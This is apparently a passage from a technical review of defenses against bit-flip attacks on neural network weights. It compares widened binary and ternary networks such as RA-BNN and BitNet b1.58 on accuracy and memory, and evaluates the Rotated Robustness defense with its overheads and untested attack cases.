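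An owner who cares only about accuracy would therefore keep the first and last layers at 32 bits. An otherwise binary ResNet-18 of ordinary width then has about 28 million weight bits and 59.9% accuracy, while the fully binary widened network needs 73 million bits to reach 60.9%. However, the smaller network keeps 32-bit weights in the layers where an attacker would look for them.

### What does widening buy at equal memory?

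Widening the network recovered 2.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 9.0 on ImageNet, but left it 1.3, 3.9 and 8.8 points less accurate than the full-precision network. The 2021 version rounds the network's growth on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet up to about 4 and 6.5 times, while the 2025 version gives 3.5 and 6 times.

An ordinary binary network stores one bit per weight, so one widened to 3.5 times as many weights takes as much memory as a normal-width network with 3.5 bits per weight. RA-BNN reports that its networks stay within the memory budget of a 2- to 6-bit model. That is true of ResNet-18 on all three datasets, apart from a fraction of a bit over 6 on ImageNet, but the widened ResNet-20 takes 7.2 bits for each original weight. The 2021 results can be compared with 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10.

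| Network | Widened binary: accuracy | Weight bits | 4-bit: accuracy | Weight bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 23.4 million | 93.13% | 44.7 million |
| VGG | 91.58% | 20.6 million | 90.76% | 18.6 million |
| ResNet-20 | 90.18% | 1.94 million | 90.27% | 1.08 million |

The widened ResNet-18 nearly matches the accuracy of the 4-bit network with half the memory, but the widened ResNet-20 needs almost twice the memory to do the same. Small networks seem to benefit least from trading precision for width.

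On ImageNet, the team compares the widened binary network only with an 8-bit one, which has 69.1% accuracy and 94 million weight bits. A 6-bit ResNet-18 would have about 70 million, slightly fewer than the widened network. It would be as inaccurate as the widened network only if going from 8 bits to 6 lowered its accuracy by 8 points. That is unlikely, since the same step lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy by only half a point in *T-BFA*. At equal memory, an ordinary low-bit network is probably more accurate on ImageNet, and the reason to use the widened binary one is its resistance to bit flips.

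A wider network performs more operations as well as using more memory. The 2025 version argues that one-bit arithmetic makes up for the extra width because it takes roughly a tenth of the usual computation. This saving requires software or hardware that can use one-bit operations.

### Better training instead of more weights

Researchers have also made binary networks more accurate without making them larger. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with the first and last layers in higher precision, *RA-BNN* lists accuracies of 51.2% for XNOR-Net, 56.4% for Bi-Real Net, 58.1% for IR-Net and 59.9% for RBNN. *Improving Binary Neural Networks through Fully Utilizing Latent Weights* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reached 63.4% with ResNet-18 and 67.0% with the deeper ResNet-34. Its ResNet-18 was more accurate than the best widened RA-BNN, which scored 62.9% with about six times as many weights.

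In ordinary binary training, the real-valued latent weights only collect small updates until a sign changes. Xu and colleagues also run them as a second network on the same images, and add a penalty that pulls the binary network's final features toward those of the real-valued one. The penalty also pulls together the features of images in the same class. The developer discards the latent weights after training, as usual, so the finished network is no larger.

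The latent weights need adjustment before they are useful for this. When the group replaced the binary weights with them in a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82.37% to 41.13%. It rose to 80.89% after they recalculated the batch normalization averages and replaced the binary activations with real-valued ones.

These results are from 2021, and later designs may have come closer to full precision. One higher figure in the attack literature is doubtful. Kundu and colleagues list QuickNet, a binary network they attacked, at 73.6% on ImageNet. *Larq Compute Engine* (2020), which introduced QuickNet, describes it as more accurate and faster than earlier binary models, but 73.6% would put it 6.6 points above the ResNet-34 that Xu and colleagues presented as a new state of the art a year later. As noted earlier, Kundu and colleagues' figures for XNOR-Net and Bi-Real Net are also higher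 than those in *RA-BNN*, so their QuickNet figure may be too high as well.

### Ternary language models trained from scratch

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) provides the most direct comparison for language models. It introduced BitNet b1.58, a design with ternary weights and 8-bit activations, and compared it with full-precision LLaMA-style models of the same size. At three billion parameters, ternary weights caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The ternary model had a perplexity of 9.91, against 10.04 for the full-precision model. (Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.) On seven question-answering tests, the ternary model averaged 50.2% and the full-precision model 49.7%.

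Ma and colleagues then trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the two-billion-parameter model from the previous section, on four trillion tokens of text. They compared it with five full-precision models on 16 tests. The table shows three of the five models and two of the tests, MMLU (the four-option exam) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Training tokens | Memory without embeddings | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of 16 tests |
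|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T (ternary) | 4 trillion | 0.4 GB | 53.17 | 58.38 | 54.19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 2.6 GB | 60.25 | 56.79 | 55.23 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 3.2 GB | 49.24 | 45.11 | 48.70 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 GB | 51.82 | 4.40 | 42.05 |

The ternary model had the second-highest average of the six, one point behind Qwen2.5. It scored 7 points lower on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. In mathematics, it scored slightly higher on GSM8K but almost 10 points lower on MATH-500. The average wrongly treats MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, as a percentage, but leaving that test out hardly changes the gap to Qwen2.5.

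The comparison is less controlled than the 2024 one. The models were trained on different data, and Qwen2.5 has a quarter fewer parameters than the ternary model but was trained on more than four times as much text. MiniCPM is the only one with the same number of parameters, and its almost complete failure on GSM8K lowers its average. The results are good evidence that a useful ternary model is possible at this size, but they don't show how good the same model would have been with full-precision weights.

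### Why is converting a finished model worse?

In the bell-curve layer used earlier, rounding to 8 bits moves a typical weight by about 0.01s, where s is the standard deviation of the weights. Rounding to three values moves it by about 0.44s, almost 50 times as far. A finished model was not trained with errors of that size, and conversion introduces them in every layer at once.

A model trained with ternary weights uses them for every prediction during training, so the training loss already includes the rounding errors and each update can make up for some of them. BitNet also rounds its activations to 8 bits during training. Wang and colleagues point out that software can therefore reproduce the trained model exactly if it keeps the same rounding at run time.

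Ma and colleagues compared their two-billion-parameter model, BitNet, with two larger models that other developers had converted to ternary weights after training. BitNet averaged 60.7 on 11 tests, compared with 50.8 for the converted seven-billion-parameter Falcon3 and 49.8 for the converted eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the converted Llama scored 35%.

This table doesn't include the scores of the two original models, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy lost in conversion. Training from scratch doesn't guarantee quality, since OLMo-Bitnet, a ternary model with one billion parameters trained that way, averaged only 32.2, below both converted models.

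Even a milder conversion lowers accuracy. When Ma and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 bits, its average score on three tests fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with one standard method and to 51.2 with another. BitNet averaged 55.0. Both 4-bit versions still beat BitNet by at least 4 points on MMLU, but they needed 0.7 gigabytes for everything except embeddings, compared with 0.4 for BitNet.

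### How large are ternary models now?

Ternary language models have grown well beyond two billion parameters. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examines 29 of them from seven families. The largest has 235 billion parameters and was converted from Qwen3 by a method called CAT-Q. Others include Bonsai, with up to 27 billion parameters, and Maple, a reasoning model with 20 billion, of which about one billion are active for each token. The largest that the paper describes as trained from scratch is an 8-billion-parameter version of BitCPM-CANN.

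The existence of these models doesn't show how much accuracy they lose. Georganas and colleagues were interested in storage and speed. They found that 30% to 51.5% of the weights are zeros, and designed a format that stores signs only for the non-zero weights. This format makes a bit flip more dangerous, because one wrong bit in its map of non-zero weights would pair later weights with the wrong signs. The ternary models compared above with full-precision models of similar size have two or three billion parameters, and the accuracy loss could be different at 20 or 235 billion.

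The list also does not show which number formats the leading commercial models use, because Georganas and colleagues could measure only models whose weights they had. Its largest entry started as an ordinary model, so it is not evidence that anyone has trained a ternary model of that size from scratch.

### Can you adopt this defense without retraining?

The owner of a trained language model can convert it to ternary weights, as with the CAT-Q models. But the available comparisons suggest a substantial loss of quality, which the owner would have to measure on their own tasks. Matching the results of BitNet b1.58 2B4T would require training a new model.

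That means repeating every stage of training. Ma and colleagues pre-trained their model on general text and code, fine-tuned it on instructions, and then adjusted it to people's preferences between answers. They had to fine-tune it for longer than a full-precision model of similar size. Training also needs the full-size latent weights, so the model saves memory only when it is in use. Someone who downloaded an open model and has neither its training data nor the computing power can't do any of this at scale.

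Retraining is a much smaller obstacle for a small image classifier. The difficulty there is the accuracy loss shown in the table at the start of this section, because an owner may not be able to accept losing 10 points or more on a hard task.

### Rotated Robustness, a defense for finished models

An owner who doesn't want to retrain can instead use Rotated Robustness (RoR), by Liu and Chen, which keeps the weights in 8 bits. As the previous section described, a flip in a language model does the most harm when the weight multiplies an unusually large activation. RoR reduces this harm by spreading each of those activations over many channels, and it changes the weights so that the result stays the same.

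Suppose two activations are a and 0, and their weights are w₁ and w₂, so their weighted sum is a·w₁. RoR replaces the activations with a/√2 and a/√2, and the weights with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ - w₂)/√2. The sum is still a·w₁, but no weight multiplies anything larger than a/√2. Repeating this step on larger groups spreads the activation further. In one layer of Llama-2-7B with 4,096 channels, a single channel reaches a magnitude of 9.4. After 12 rounds, it contributes about 0.15 to any one channel, which is 64 times smaller.

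To set this up, the owner runs a small sample of ordinary text through the model, ranks the channels by their largest activation and chooses how far to spread each one. The software then changes the weights once and rounds them to 8 bits again. Each time the model runs, it applies the matching change to the activations, which takes extra time. Liu and Chen measured this extra time on an NVIDIA H200 GPU for four models with up to about 12 billion parameters.

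| Cost of RoR | Range over four models |
|---|---|
| Extra storage | 0.097% to 0.584% |
| Extra time to read the prompt | 5.2% to 14.1% |
| Extra time to generate a token | 0.5% to 9.8% |

The loss in quality seems small. After 30 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B with RoR had a perplexity of 5.20, compared with 5.18 for the unprotected model before any attack.

To test RoR, Liu and Chen ran BFA's progressive search on eight models and counted the bit flips needed to push perplexity past 100. The unprotected 8-bit models needed 2 to 18 flips. With RoR, two models passed that perplexity after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six stayed below it through all 100 flips tested. QuaRot, an existing rotation method for compressing language models, did about as well on five of the eight, so most of the benefit on those models probably comes from rotation in general.

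These tests leave out some of the most effective attacks. Liu and Chen used BFA's search and did not test the one by Guo and colleagues, which often breaks an 8-bit language model with a single flip. For three known single-flip failures, they calculated that an attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate each one in the rotated model. They note that these counts are not lower bounds, because a different, smaller set of flips might do the same damage.

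Like ternary weights, RoR leaves the high-precision numbers exposed. It also adds sensitive data, a list of how to reorder and mix the channels, which takes 12 kilobytes for a layer with 2,048 inputs. The experiments assume that an attacker can't change this list.

An owner can't simply add RoR to a ternary model to get both kinds of protection. Mixing ternary weights produces values other than -1, 0 and +1, so the weights would need more bits each and would again have a most significant bit.
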